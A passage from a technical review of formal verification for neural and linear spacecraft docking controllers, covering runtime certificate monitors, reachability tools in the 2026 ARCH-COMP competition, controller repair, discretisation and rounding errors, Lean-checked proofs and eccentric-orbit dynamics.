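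A small gain is useful but does not prove safety, because the analysis includes neither the speed limit nor a docking region. It also does not show that the deputy settles anywhere. Wang, Seiler and colleagues construct a system that meets all their conditions but whose runs never settle at a fixed point. But if any undisturbed run settles, all of them settle at the same point.

The docking model also has no thrust limit. Under the gain bound, a constant outside force must be at least 10/1.15 = 8.7 N to hold the deputy at rest 10 m from the point where it would otherwise settle, and the controller must push back about as hard. The benchmark's thrusters provide 1 N per axis, so its deputy could match this behaviour only within a metre or two of that point. The model is also a forward Euler approximation, in which one second of thrust changes the velocity but not yet the position.

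### Checking a certificate in flight

If a certificate is too large to verify everywhere, a computer can check it along the path the spacecraft is taking. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) tests this on a linearised satellite rendezvous model with six state variables, in which the chaser must stay in the target's line of sight. The certificate is a barrier function B in the form of a ReLU network.

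Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor computes a region containing every state the spacecraft could reach within a chosen lookahead time, using any thrust within its limits. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends there. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the present state and an unsafe one for the edge of the certified set, where B = 0. It then checks the barrier condition on the linear pieces of B along that edge and triggers a fail-safe controller if the condition does not hold. The monitor needs the thrust limits but not the policy's weights.

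For comparison, they tried to verify each certificate in advance with *SEEV* (2024), an exact verifier for ReLU barrier functions. It verified a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons in 50 seconds and one with four layers of 8 neurons in 253 seconds, but did not finish within two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 available. For the certificate that *SEEV* could not prove valid or invalid, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead. These violations showed that the certificate was invalid, which two hours of advance verification had not revealed. The certificate was still good enough for most runs over short periods.

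A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the spacecraft could go, even if the policy would not have taken it there. A longer lookahead gives earlier warnings but also covers more states that the spacecraft will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the spacecraft is already close to the edge of the certified set, the fail-safe may act too late.

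## Reachability: enclosing every trajectory of the closed loop

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor has no information about the policy, so it has to allow for every thrust within the limits. A tool that has the network's weights can work out which thrusts the policy would command, and so can compute a much smaller region before the flight. This method, called *forward reachability*, moves a whole set of starting states forward one second at a time until the run ends. It needs no trained certificate, and it follows one fixed policy, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi computation searches for the best possible thrust. However, the tool has to work through every step of the run, and its errors can build up.

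### One cycle of the computation

A cycle begins with a set of states, such as all positions with x and y between 70 and 106 m and all velocities up to 0.28 m/s on each axis. The tool then does three things:

1. It encloses all the thrusts that the network returns for states in the set.
2. It moves the set forward by one second under those thrusts.
3. It checks that every state in the new set, and every state on the way there, obeys the speed limit.

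The new set is the starting point for the next cycle.

For the first step, many tools describe sets as *zonotopes*, which are flat-sided, symmetric shapes of the form

c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …, with each ε between −1 and 1

Here c is the centre, and each vector g stretches the shape in one direction. A network layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs, which turns one zonotope into another without error. Each neuron then applies the tanh function, which bends the shape. The tool encloses the tanh curve between two parallel lines and adds a new ε to represent the gap between them.

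The width depends heavily on the range of the neuron's input. For an input between −1 and 1, a standard choice of lines leaves an uncertainty of ±0.34. For an input between −0.1 and 0.1, it leaves only ±0.0007. The computed bounds on the network's outputs are therefore nearly exact for a small set of states but can be much too wide for a large one.

The second step is easy for this plant. *Spacecraft Docking*, a worked example from the developers of JuliaReach, one of the competing tools, treats the two thrusts as extra state variables that stay constant for one second. It describes the next state with polynomials of first order in the starting state, which is enough for a linear plant.

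While the thrusters are off, even crude shapes enclose the set tightly. If a tool draws a new axis-aligned box around the set after every second of coasting, the ranges of position and velocity after 40 seconds are less than 1% wider than the true ones. Almost all the excess width in a docking proof must therefore come from the thrust.

### Why the enclosure grows

A policy normally makes trajectories more alike because it slows fast deputies and speeds up slow ones. A tool can reproduce this effect only if it keeps track of which thrust belongs to which state.

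If a policy removes 5% of the deputy's velocity every second, and the possible velocities start between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, the true range after one second is ±0.095 m/s. But if the tool uses only the bounds of ±0.1 m/s on the starting velocity and ±0.005 m/s on the change from thrust, it must include the case where the fastest deputy sped up, so it returns ±0.105 m/s. After 40 cycles, the true range has shrunk to ±0.013 m/s and the enclosure has grown to ±0.70 m/s, well above the docking speed limit.

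Zonotope tools avoid the worst of this by writing the thrust as a linear function of the state plus a remainder. If the set has half-width w and the remainder contributes an error e, the next half-width is

w′ = 0.95w + e

With a constant e, the enclosure settles at 20e, because the controller keeps shrinking old errors. But the remainder comes from the curvature of the network, so it usually grows roughly with the square of the width:

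w′ = 0.95w + c·w²

The sequence has a threshold at c·w = 0.05. Below it, the set shrinks and the remainder shrinks even faster, so the proof gets easier with every step. Above it, the set grows, which makes the next remainder larger, and the enclosure soon becomes useless. A real docking controller has four state variables and a complicated network, so no single threshold applies to it. But the model explains how a tool can succeed easily from one starting set and fail completely from another only twice as wide.

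Boxes lose further precision because they keep the range of positions and the range of velocities but not the relationship between them. Under a policy that slows the deputy on approach, the states nearest the chief are also the slowest. A box around all the reachable states includes some that are both near and fast, which the deputy never reaches.

### The docking task in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, the annual verification competition, published its 2026 results for neural network controllers on 3 July. The docking policy has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, and the tools must show that it keeps the spacecraft within the speed limit for 40 seconds from every state in the starting set above.

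No tool managed this. Sasaki and colleagues list the result as "unknown" for CORA and JuliaReach, and list no docking result for the other two entrants, CROWN-Reach and immrax. JuliaReach did produce a proof in about 7 seconds when its developers halved the maximum starting speed on each axis to 0.14 m/s. They kept the same starting positions, so the reduced set covers a quarter of the original.

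*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's runs of five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. Kresse and colleagues note that none of those entries certified the full starting region either.

These verdicts are inconclusive rather than evidence against the network, and both teams' simulations looked safe.

### How much does the thin margin explain?

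Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear safety rule in the competition. They consider both the plant and the controller fairly simple. Another possible cause is the starting set, which comes very close to the limit.

The table shows the margin of the fastest deputies at the corner nearest the chief, 99 m away.

| | Original starting set | Speeds halved |
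|---|---|---|
| Fastest start (m/s) | 0.396 | 0.198 |
| Speed limit at the nearest corner (m/s) | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| Margin (m/s) | 0.007 | 0.205 |
| Time for full thrust to use up the margin (s) | 0.06 | 1.7 |

One second of full thrust on both axes can change the speed by 0.118 m/s, which is 16 times the original margin. A tool must therefore bound the thrust quite tightly from the first command.

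Some tools might bound the thrust once for the whole starting set, without tracking which state produced which thrust, and then enclose the resulting states in a box. After one second, that box stays within the speed limit only if the thrust bound is no wider than about ±0.05 N on each axis. With so little thrust, a policy would need more than a minute to stop a deputy drifting away at 0.28 m/s, so the trained policy almost certainly uses more somewhere in the set, and such a tool would fail to verify the speed limit in the first second. If the starting speeds were halved, the same tool would verify the first second using only the 1 N thrust limit.

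So the thin margin makes the task much harder for a tool that works with one large set, but it affects only a small part of that set. About 5% of the starting states are within 0.118 m/s of the limit, and none of the states in the halved set are. Splitting the starting set lets a tool concentrate on the difficult part, although halving the ranges of all four state variables multiplies the number of pieces by 16 each time.

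The margin cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grew explosively and would eventually have violated almost any speed limit. JuliaReach succeeded with halved speeds, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the margin. Halving the speeds both widened the margin and gave the network a smaller range of inputs, which makes the thrust easier to enclose. A cleaner test would keep the original ranges but move the starting positions 100 m farther out on each axis, making the margin at the nearest corner 0.30 m/s. If a tool still failed, the problem would be with the network.

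The organisers' explanation also needs a qualification, because the square roots in the speed limit cause no loss by themselves. In its worked example, JuliaReach draws a box around each reachable set and compares the largest speed in the box with the smallest limit in the box. This test is exact for a box because any velocity in the box can occur at any position in it, so a single state has both the largest speed and the nearest position, where the limit is smallest.

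The loss comes from enclosing the whole set in a single box. At the far corner of the starting set, 150 m from the chief, the limit is 0.508 m/s, which is 0.105 m/s higher than at the near corner. If distant deputies use that extra speed, the box combines their speed with the position of the nearest deputy, and the tool reports a violation that cannot happen. With a linear safety rule, the tool could check a slanted zonotope without a box. The nonlinear limit therefore contributes to the failure, but splitting the set or using many linear limits, as Mandal and colleagues did with 400 directions, reduces the loss.

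### A nonlinear plant that was easier

The same competition includes a task in which a network controls the orientation of a rigid body. The body's equations are much harder to work with than the linear CW equations because they contain products of up to three state variables. There are six of these variables, three for the angular velocity and three for the orientation. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and updates the torques every 0.1 seconds. The tools have to show that the body avoids a small unsafe region for 3 seconds, or 30 updates.

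CROWN-Reach proved this in 3.2 seconds, CORA in 5.2 and JuliaReach in 7.2. The result for immrax is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues mark it as a violation in their table but call it verified in the text. immrax also solves a slightly different problem, in which the network updates the torques continuously instead of holding them for 0.1 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already identified this as the reason for its differing result in 2025.

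The proofs are probably quick mainly because the starting set is tiny. Each of the six variables starts within an interval of width 0.01, while the angular velocities are around 0.5 radians per second. Over such a small set, both the network and the plant are nearly linear. In the docking task, each velocity component ranges from −0.28 to 0.28 m/s, so the set includes deputies flying towards the chief, away from it and past it, and the network has to respond to them differently.

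The safety rule is also easier to satisfy. The unsafe region is a box, so the body is safe whenever at least one of its six variables is outside the box's range for that variable.

A third task supports the idea that the size of the starting set matters more than the plant. The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor over this full set, but succeeded when its developers made the starting ranges 100 times narrower. CROWN-Reach verified the full set in 58 minutes by dividing it into 1,024 pieces. CORA took 33 seconds, so the choice of shapes and settings also matters a great deal.

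### Remembering the starting state

An obvious way to keep the link between state and thrust is to avoid starting afresh from a box after every second. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines this idea with repeated splitting in a tool called CLIPPER, released in September 2026.

CLIPPER first makes a quick pass with boxes, which gives rough ranges for every state variable and neuron. If the boxes are too loose to prove the property, it makes a second pass that bounds each later state by linear functions of the *starting* state. In the earlier braking example, the second pass records the velocity after 40 seconds as about 0.13 times the starting velocity, plus the accumulated remainders. These bounds show that the controller has brought the deputies' velocities closer together.

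If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split the set of states, both at the start and at intermediate steps, and treat the pieces separately. Akinwande and colleagues tested intermediate splitting on the attitude task with a fixed budget of 96 pieces. Splitting only the starting set took 2,272 seconds, while allowing intermediate splits took 2,619 seconds and made the final enclosure 1.7 times smaller by volume.

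CLIPPER was compared with five other tools on the competition's 2025 tasks, with the plants' continuous motion replaced by forward Euler steps. It certified six of the eight instances in which the required property holds. On the attitude task, CLIPPER took 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 for CROWN-Reach and 20 for immrax. CORA had solved the continuous version of that task but was inconclusive on the discretized version.

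Docking was one of CLIPPER's two failures. CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax were inconclusive on it as well, and the other two tools could not handle it because they accept only ReLU networks. This comparison did not include JuliaReach.

Akinwande and colleagues do not analyse the docking failure, but their account of the other tasks suggests an explanation. In those tasks, most of the important error came from enclosing the plant, so CLIPPER always split states and never neurons. The docking plant is linear and contributes no such error. The remaining error comes from the 512 tanh neurons over a wide set of states, and from reporting each reachable set as a box, which they name as CLIPPER's main limitation.

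### Controllers that are constant on cells

Kresse and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a controller whose thrust a tool can enclose exactly. Their method, ReachECO, uses the cell-based networks described earlier, which return one fixed thrust in each cell.

The docking controllers have 161 thresholds on each of the four state variables, which divide the state space into about 690 million cells. A typical cell spans about 0.006 m/s in each velocity component. The network is a circuit of small lookup tables, so an engineer can change the thrust in one cell without affecting any other.

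The tool cuts every box of states along the cell boundaries, so the number of boxes can grow quickly. To limit this growth, it merges boxes that land in the same cell. If a merged box seems to break the speed limit, the tool repeats the step without merging to check whether the violation disappears.

ReachECO also checks the motion between commands. It divides each second into 10 segments and encloses all the states in each. If it finds a possible violation, it repeats the check with 100 segments. At full thrust on one axis, using 10 segments adds about 0.004 m/s to the velocity range, which is more than half the margin at the near corner. With 100 segments, the addition is about 0.0004 m/s.

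### Turning failed proofs into repairs

A failed proof normally leaves the engineer with a choice between retraining the whole network and giving up. ReachECO uses the failure to decide which cells to change:

1. It follows the reachable boxes forward until one of them might break the speed limit during the next second.
2. It looks for a different thrust that keeps this box safe. If it finds none, it goes back one second and looks for a thrust that allows two safe seconds, and so on.
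3. A constraint solver chooses one thrust for each affected cell, so that all the repairs found so far work together and the controller stays close to the original.
4. The forward computation resumes with the repaired controller. The proof is complete only after a full pass that needs no further repairs.

Going back to an earlier time is important for systems that cannot stop quickly. In docking it was rarely necessary, because the thrusters can brake about 70 times as hard as the speed limit requires at 100 m. The tool had to go back an extra second in only 21 cases, all caused by motion between commands. It took replacement thrusts from a simple backup controller that steers the spacecraft towards the chief at 0.15 m/s.

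Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers and certified all of them from starting positions with x and y between 70 and 120 m, a square with nearly twice the area of the competition's. The range of velocities is the same. The fastest deputies at the nearest corner therefore have the same margin of 0.007 m/s.

| Controller | Safe test runs before repair (%) | Cells changed | Time for proof and repair (hours) | Reward before repair | Reward after repair |
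|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.38 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 3,309 | 1.09 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

Even for the third controller, the changes affect less than 0.001% of the cells. Most of the changes are near the docking region, where the speed limit is lowest. Knowing which states the deputy can reach keeps the repairs small. Without it, one would have to patch every cell from which a violation might occur, which Kresse and colleagues estimate would take at least 87,000 extra lookup tables for each controller. Their repairs took between zero and about 6,400.

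The proofs run until every box has entered the docking square, so they cover arrival as well as the speed limit. This takes more than 850 steps, compared with 40 in the competition. The longer proofs also involve far more orbital motion. In 850 seconds the chief covers 50 degrees of its orbit, and a deputy that started at rest 100 m above it and coasted would climb another 107 m. In 40 seconds the deputy would climb 25 cm.

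None of the three controllers is the competition's network. Kresse and colleagues include that network in their comparison, and its average reward is slightly higher, at 3.10, but they have no proof for it. ReachECO cannot repair the network, because a tanh network has no cells with constant thrust. So neither ReachECO nor CLIPPER has solved the competition's task.

The result helps explain why the task is hard. ReachECO handled the same plant, the same nonlinear speed limit and the same thin margin, over a larger starting set and a run more than 20 times as long, so none of these is an insurmountable obstacle by itself. The biggest remaining difference is the controller, which suggests that the competing tools fail mainly because they cannot enclose a smooth network's thrust tightly enough over so many states.

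For an engineer who is free to choose the controller, the cell-based design loses little performance on this task and allows a proof in about an hour. It may not extend easily to larger problems. With the same 161 thresholds per variable, three-dimensional docking, which has six state variables, would have about 18 trillion cells. The tool only has to visit the cells that the deputy can reach, but Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

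## Time steps, rounding and machine-checked proofs

Even if the CW equations described the spacecraft perfectly, a proof about it could still be wrong. The proof may use an approximate formula to calculate the deputy's state from one second to the next. It may check the speed limit only when the policy issues a command. The checking program and the flight computer also both round numbers. These errors are mostly small in the docking benchmark, but a proof has to show that they are small.

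### Euler steps and the exact map

The exact one-step map follows from the closed-form solution and has no error at the moments when commands change. Forward Euler is a simpler formula. It assumes that the state keeps changing at its present rate for the whole step, of length T:

s′ = s + T(As + Bu)

Sasaki and colleagues use Euler steps to define the discrete-time versions of the competition's tasks. Mandal and colleagues use the exact map.

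To see what Euler does to a coasting deputy, take an eigenvalue λ of A. Over one step, the exact map multiplies the corresponding motion by e^(λT), while Euler multiplies it by 1 + λT. For the once-per-orbit oscillation, λ = ±i·n. The exact factor has length 1, so the oscillation keeps its size forever. The Euler factor has length

√(1 + n²T²)

which is always greater than 1, so every closed ellipse becomes a slowly widening spiral.

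| Time step | Growth per orbit | Time for the ellipse to double in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.32% | 15 days |
| 10 seconds | 3.3% | 1.5 days |
| 60 seconds | 21% | 6 hours |

Over the competition's 40 seconds, a 100 m ellipse grows by 2 mm, too little to affect any docking proof. The growth matters for a backup that parks the deputy on an ellipse for days, or for a planner with one-minute steps. Euler steps also break the coasting proof, which relied on v² − 3n²x² staying constant, because each step increases that quantity by T²(ẍ² + n²ẋ²). A verifier using them could therefore report that a deputy on the edge of the coasting set leaves it when the real one stays inside. With one-second steps, the error in speed there is less than a millionth of a metre per second.

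The Euler model's position error is larger with thrust, because each command affects the position only from the next step on. Ignoring the small orbital terms, the position error after any sequence of commands is half a time step multiplied by the total change in velocity. A deputy that brakes from 0.4 m/s to rest at full thrust covers 0.97 m in reality and 1.17 m in the Euler model. This error is on the safe side for braking, but the model underestimates how far a deputy travels when it speeds up towards an obstacle, which is unsafe.

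With a strong controller, the Euler model can be stable when the exact dynamics are unstable. Suppose a linear law applies 1 m/s² of acceleration back towards the target for each metre of offset, and 2.2 m/s² against the motion for each m/s of speed. With one-second Euler steps, the deputy's errors eventually shrink to 56% of their size every second. Under the exact map, they eventually grow by 26% every second. A stability proof for the Euler model would be mathematically valid, but the spacecraft would still oscillate out of control.

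### Between two commands

The barrier function condition ḣ ≥ −γh guarantees safety if a filter enforces it at every instant, but a filter that runs once a second enforces it only at the start of each second.

Suppose a deputy 100 m behind the chief is flying straight at it at the speed limit of 0.405 m/s, and the policy commands 1 N upwards. Upward thrust is at right angles to the motion, so at that instant it doesn't change the speed. The filter adds 0.01 N of braking to follow the falling limit and leaves the upward thrust unchanged. But the thrusters hold the command, so the upward velocity builds up. One second later the deputy is flying at 0.413 m/s, about 0.009 m/s over the limit.

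Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, give a margin that prevents this. With h non-negative on the safe set, their strongest condition becomes

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½T·η

where γ is now a number between 0 and 1, and η is the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall during the step. At a time τ into the step, h is at least h₀ + ḣ₀τ − ½ητ², where h₀ and ḣ₀ are the values at the start. Substituting the condition gives at least (1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ), which is never negative. They prove that this margin is at most half as large as one based on Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast each term in the condition can change.

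For the deputy at 100 m, a cautious value of the margin is 0.024 m/s², or 0.29 N of extra braking, which the thrusters can easily provide. However, the filter then starts to brake when the deputy is still about 0.024 m/s below the limit. This gap grows with the square of the time step, so sending ten commands per second would reduce it to about 0.0002 m/s.

Computation time also reduces the margin. In the terminal-approach study by Ogri and colleagues, the filter's output arrives 0.05 seconds after the measurement. A periodic filter that ignored this delay violated the barrier condition, although the deputy stayed in the safe set in that run. The tightened filter satisfied the condition throughout. With this method, their safe set allows a delay of at most about 0.06 seconds, so the same proof would not work for a command that arrives a second late.

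Checking the next state avoids much of this problem. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves that checking h at the next command is enough if a margin proportional to the time step is added. In the docking benchmark, a margin covering the largest possible change in h over one second would be about 0.12 m/s, but the structure of the CW equations permits a far smaller one.

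While the thrust is constant, the velocity changes almost linearly between two commands. The Coriolis and tidal terms make it deviate from a straight line by at most 0.00003 m/s. Outside the docking circle, the distance to the chief falls at most 2.5 cm below a straight line between its end values, which lowers the speed limit by at most 0.00005 m/s. So a proof that uses the exact map and leaves a margin of 0.0001 m/s at every command also covers every instant in between. If Mandal and colleagues lowered the speed limit in their unsafe region by that margin and their proof still succeeded, it would also hold between control steps.

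Such a violation can occur between time steps. A deputy that passes 0.6 m from the chief at 0.20124 m/s obeys the speed limit half a second before and half a second after its closest approach, but exceeds it in between by less than 0.00001 m/s, which is too little to affect any docking mechanism. However, a deputy flying at 10 m/s near a 10 m keep-out zone can be exactly on the boundary at two checks one second apart and pass 1.3 m inside it between them.

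Reachability tools can enclose the whole path between commands, so they don't need the margin. Kresse and colleagues do this, as does *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026).

### Checking a proof with fractions

Verification programs usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Most rounding errors are harmless, but a proof often depends on a number's sign, which rounding can change. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) describe a rounding error in their own software. For a quantity that shrinks by a factor of 0.99996 per step, a floating-point logarithm put one of their bounds at 10,000 steps, but exact arithmetic requires 10,001.

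They avoid the problem by checking certificates with fractions. The controllers are linear laws u = Kz, where z contains the deputy's position and velocity and K is a table of eight gains. The certificates are quadratic functions V(z) = zᵀPz. To show that V falls at every step, one must show that some other quadratic function is positive everywhere except at zero, and a short calculation decides this. For example,

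2a² + 4ab + 3b² = 2(a + b)² + b²

is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it can't be negative. With b² in place of 3b², the result would be 2(a + b)² − b², and the negative weight would lead the checker to reject the candidate. The same procedure works for the four state variables. It takes milliseconds, and with fractions it has no rounding error.

For selected designs, a program then writes the proof in Lean, a language whose small kernel checks every logical step. The Lean file contains the squares and their exact weights, so Lean only has to check an identity and some inequalities. Another proof shows that the coefficients match the stated mean motion, time step and gains. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, are building a general library for such work, with a stability theorem that covers continuous, discrete and hybrid systems.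 Jain and colleagues generate their proofs from templates instead.

A machine-checked proof still needs an audit. The first version of the audit read the list of assumptions from Lean's build log, which a file can forge by printing false text, and it accepted a "proof" of a false statement. The current version queries Lean directly and allows only its three standard axioms. Human reviewers still have to check whether a theorem says what the engineers meant, because Lean can't check that.

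### A certified docking time

The docking task in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* covers the last metre or so of an approach. The deputy starts from one of three states, 1.1 to 1.3 m from the target and at rest or nearly so. It has docked when the norm of its state vector, with position in metres and velocity in metres per second, is at most 0.02. The model uses one-second Euler steps and, at first, unlimited thrust. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus 0.5 m/s per metre of distance from the target. This limit rises with distance more than 200 times as steeply as the benchmark's, so it restricts the deputy much less.

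A certificate must satisfy three inequalities:

1. V(z′) ≤ ρV(z) for some ρ below 1, so V shrinks by a fixed share at every step.
2. V(z) ≥ α|z|² for some positive α, so a small V means a small error.
3. v² − 0.25r² ≤ λV(z), where λ times a chosen level c is at most 0.04.

The third condition implies the speed limit. In every state with V ≤ c, v² is at most 0.04 + 0.25r², which never exceeds (0.2 + 0.5r)². Because V only falls, a deputy that starts with V ≤ c obeys the limit at every later command. The first two conditions bound the docking time. After k steps, α|z|² is at most ρᵏ times the largest starting value of V, and the certified bound is the first k at which this guarantees an error of 0.02 or less. In one typical design, ρ is 0.772, and the deputy provably docks within 38 seconds and stays docked.

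Jain and colleagues compared methods for proposing the gains and certificate, giving each method 20 runs of up to 534 proposals each. In the runs with a language model, the model wrote about one proposal in eight, and random mutation produced the rest. They used the same set-up for a pursuit task, in which the target can thrust at up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction and the certificate bounds how close the deputy is sure to get.

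| Proposer | Certified docking time (s, median) | Certified capture radius (cm, median) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 38 | 2.96 |
| gpt-6-astra | 38.5 | 2.86 |
| Classical certificate optimiser | 40 | 2.86 |
| Classical synthesis by convex optimisation | 52 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 4.01 |
| Random mutation | 152 | 4.14 |
| CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary optimiser | 182 | 4.45 |
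| Grid search over gains | – | 3.39 |

The two leading language models beat the standard classical methods on every run. Most of that lead came from choosing the certificate to suit the objective. When Jain and colleagues added a classical optimiser that also chooses the certificate this way, they detected no difference on docking between it and either leading model.

The search method mattered more than the source of the proposed designs. When random mutation was run again with designs selected by simulated cost alone, none of the 10,120 new designs passed the exact check. When half of the places among the survivors were reserved for certified designs, 515 passed. Later attempts to find new certificates for the 9,399 most plausible controllers from the unverified search succeeded for only 2. The rest are not necessarily unsafe, since another kind of certificate might exist. But for this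 family of proofs, optimising performance first and looking for a proof later was a poor strategy.

Orbital mechanics has very little effect on this task. Rechecking the leading designs with the mean motion of a geostationary orbit, about one fifteenth of the original value, changed the median bounds by at most one step. The gpt-6-astra designs include gains that cancel the Coriolis terms, and setting those gains to zero added about one second.

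### Thrust limits, noise and rounding

After the search, Jain and colleagues checked 12 docking designs with thrust limited to 0.2 m/s² per axis. Each of the two thruster axes can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so there are nine cases, each needing its own sum of squares. Eleven designs passed, with docking bounds between 1.0 and 2.2 times as long as before. The researchers found no certificate for the twelfth, which came from the certificate optimiser. These theorems cover docking but not the speed limit.

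The gap may be easy to close for designs that command less acceleration. In half of the gpt-6-astra runs, the largest command anywhere in the certified set is at most about 0.06 m/s², and it does not exceed 0.094 m/s² in any run. If the thrusters never reach their limit inside a set that the deputy cannot leave, the original proof applies unchanged, including the part that covers the speed limit. However, the published maxima are measurements, so it would still be necessary to prove that the commands stay below the thrusters' limit.

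Measurement errors reach the spacecraft through the controller. If the computer measures z + e instead of z, it commands an extra thrust of Ke. V then no longer shrinks to zero but obeys

V(z′) ≤ ρV(z) + δ

and eventually settles at or below δ/(1 − ρ). All 24 docking and pursuit designs that Jain and colleagues examined keep a certificate under such errors, and Lean has checked the theorems. The permitted error is small. For docking, it is between 0.0005 and 0.001 in the combined units, which is half a millimetre to a millimetre if the velocity measurement is perfect. With errors up to half that size, the certified docking time is between 1.05 and 2.1 times as long.

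Rounding in the flight computer matters far less. Each thrust command is a sum of four products, so in single precision, which carries about seven digits, its relative error is less than a millionth unless large terms cancel. Single precision reduced the permitted measurement error by at most 0.4%, and double precision made no visible difference. The Lean proof assumes the bound on the rounding error, so someone still has to confirm it for the actual processor.

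### The same designs on the exact map

All the Lean proofs about docking and pursuit use Euler steps. Jain and colleagues therefore rechecked the 24 designs under zero-order hold, keeping each design's gains and matrix P. The exact map contains sines and cosines, which are not fractions, so the team bounded each entry between two fractions less than 10⁻²¹ apart and checked every map within those bounds.

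All 12 docking designs kept a certificate, and their guaranteed times changed by factors of 0.78 to 1.08. Eight designs needed at most three more seconds, and the other four needed less time than before.

The pursuit designs also kept certificates, but the six with the tightest capture radii had exploited the Euler model. Their radii grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, compared with 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. The designs that had led the ranking, including those from gpt-6-astra, gpt-5.6-sol and the certificate optimiser, lost their lead.

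The gains explain much of the difference. The best pursuit law applies about 0.75 m/s² per metre of offset and 1.75 m/s² per m/s of speed. With Euler steps, the slowest-fading error shrinks to 25% of its size each second, which is close to the fastest correction possible. Under the exact map, it shrinks only to 68% and changes sign every second as the deputy overshoots. Euler steps also omit up to 1.3 cm of displacement per second for typical docking designs, whose acceleration peaks at about 0.03 m/s² in simulation, and up to 46 cm in pursuit, where it peaks at 0.9 m/s².

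These rechecks use exact fractions but not Lean, and their results hold only at the moments when commands change. Because the speed limit is steep, the time between commands matters more here than in the benchmark. A deputy coasting straight past the target at 0.206 m/s can satisfy the certificate's version of the limit at two successive commands but exceed it by 0.006 m/s halfway between them.

### What a neural policy would add

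The method is quick because a linear control law, a linear plant and a quadratic certificate combine into one quadratic inequality. If the inequality holds near the target, it holds everywhere, and a simple induction extends the result to repeated steps. Adding just two thrust limits replaces the single inequality with nine cases that hold only in a bounded region.

A ReLU policy multiplies the number of cases again, and a Lean proof would need a checkable reason for every combination of neuron states that the solver rules out. For a tanh network, the proof would need exact coefficients for the functions that bound each neuron's output.

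Templates may not cover such proofs, so a language model might have to write them. In a first test, a coding agent restored two missing cases of the thrust-limit proof when it was given the key identity, but failed in all four attempts without it. With no proof plan, gpt-oss-120b completed none of 11 proofs. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence of what stronger provers could do.

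Rounding would also matter more. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers that are sound for a network with unlimited precision are not checking the deployed network, which rounds and whose result depends on the order of the additions. *TAO* (2025) points out that this order can vary with the software and with how the processor schedules the work.

Most neurons in Mandal and colleagues' policy sum about 20 products. In single precision, the rounding error in such a sum is at most about 10⁻⁶ times the total of the terms' absolute values, while their certificate guarantees a decrease in its value of only 10⁻⁷ per step. Whether rounding can cancel that decrease depends on how much a small change in thrust changes the certificate's value. A proof for the flight computer would have to bound that sensitivity or require a larger decrease from the start.

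## Eccentric orbits and nonlinear gravity

Replacing Euler steps with the exact map removes an error in solving the CW equations, but the equations themselves are approximate. Their derivation assumes the chief's orbit is circular and the separation is much smaller than the orbit's radius.

Real orbits are never exactly circular. An orbit's eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) gives typical values of 0.001 to 0.01 in low Earth orbit, 0.05 to 0.3 for capture orbits around Mars, and up to 0.73 for transfer orbits to geostationary altitude. With e = 0.01, an orbit of the benchmark's size ranges in altitude from about 780 to 920 km.

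### The terms that the CW equations leave out

On an eccentric orbit, the chief's distance R from the Earth's centre changes, and so does the rate ω at which Hill's frame turns. If gravity is still linearised, the result is the *Tschauner-Hempel equations*, which J. Tschauner and P. Hempel published in 1965. *Far-Field Minimum-Fuel Spacecraft Rendezvous using Koopman Operator and ℓ2/ℓ1 Optimization* (2020) writes them with time as the variable. In Hill's axes they are:

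ẍ = (ω² + 2μ/R³)x + ω̇y + 2ωẏ + F_x/m

ÿ = (ω² − μ/R³)y − ω̇x − 2ωẋ + F_y/m

z̈ = −(μ/R³)z + F_z/m

For a small eccentricity, let θ = nt, with time now counted from perigee, the chief's closest point to the Earth. To first order in e, ω is n(1 + 2e cos θ) and μ/R³ is n²(1 + 3e cos θ). Substituting these gives the CW equations plus the following accelerations:

along x: e(10n²x cos θ − 2n²y sin θ + 4nẏ cos θ)

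along y: e(2n²x sin θ + n²y cos θ − 4nẋ cos θ)

along z: −3en²z cos θ

The largest position-dependent term is 10en²x at perigee, or 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² for e = 0.01 and x = 100 m. For a deputy flying at the speed limit, the change in the Coriolis term is larger, at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ m/s², but it still acts at right angles to the velocity and so cannot change the speed.

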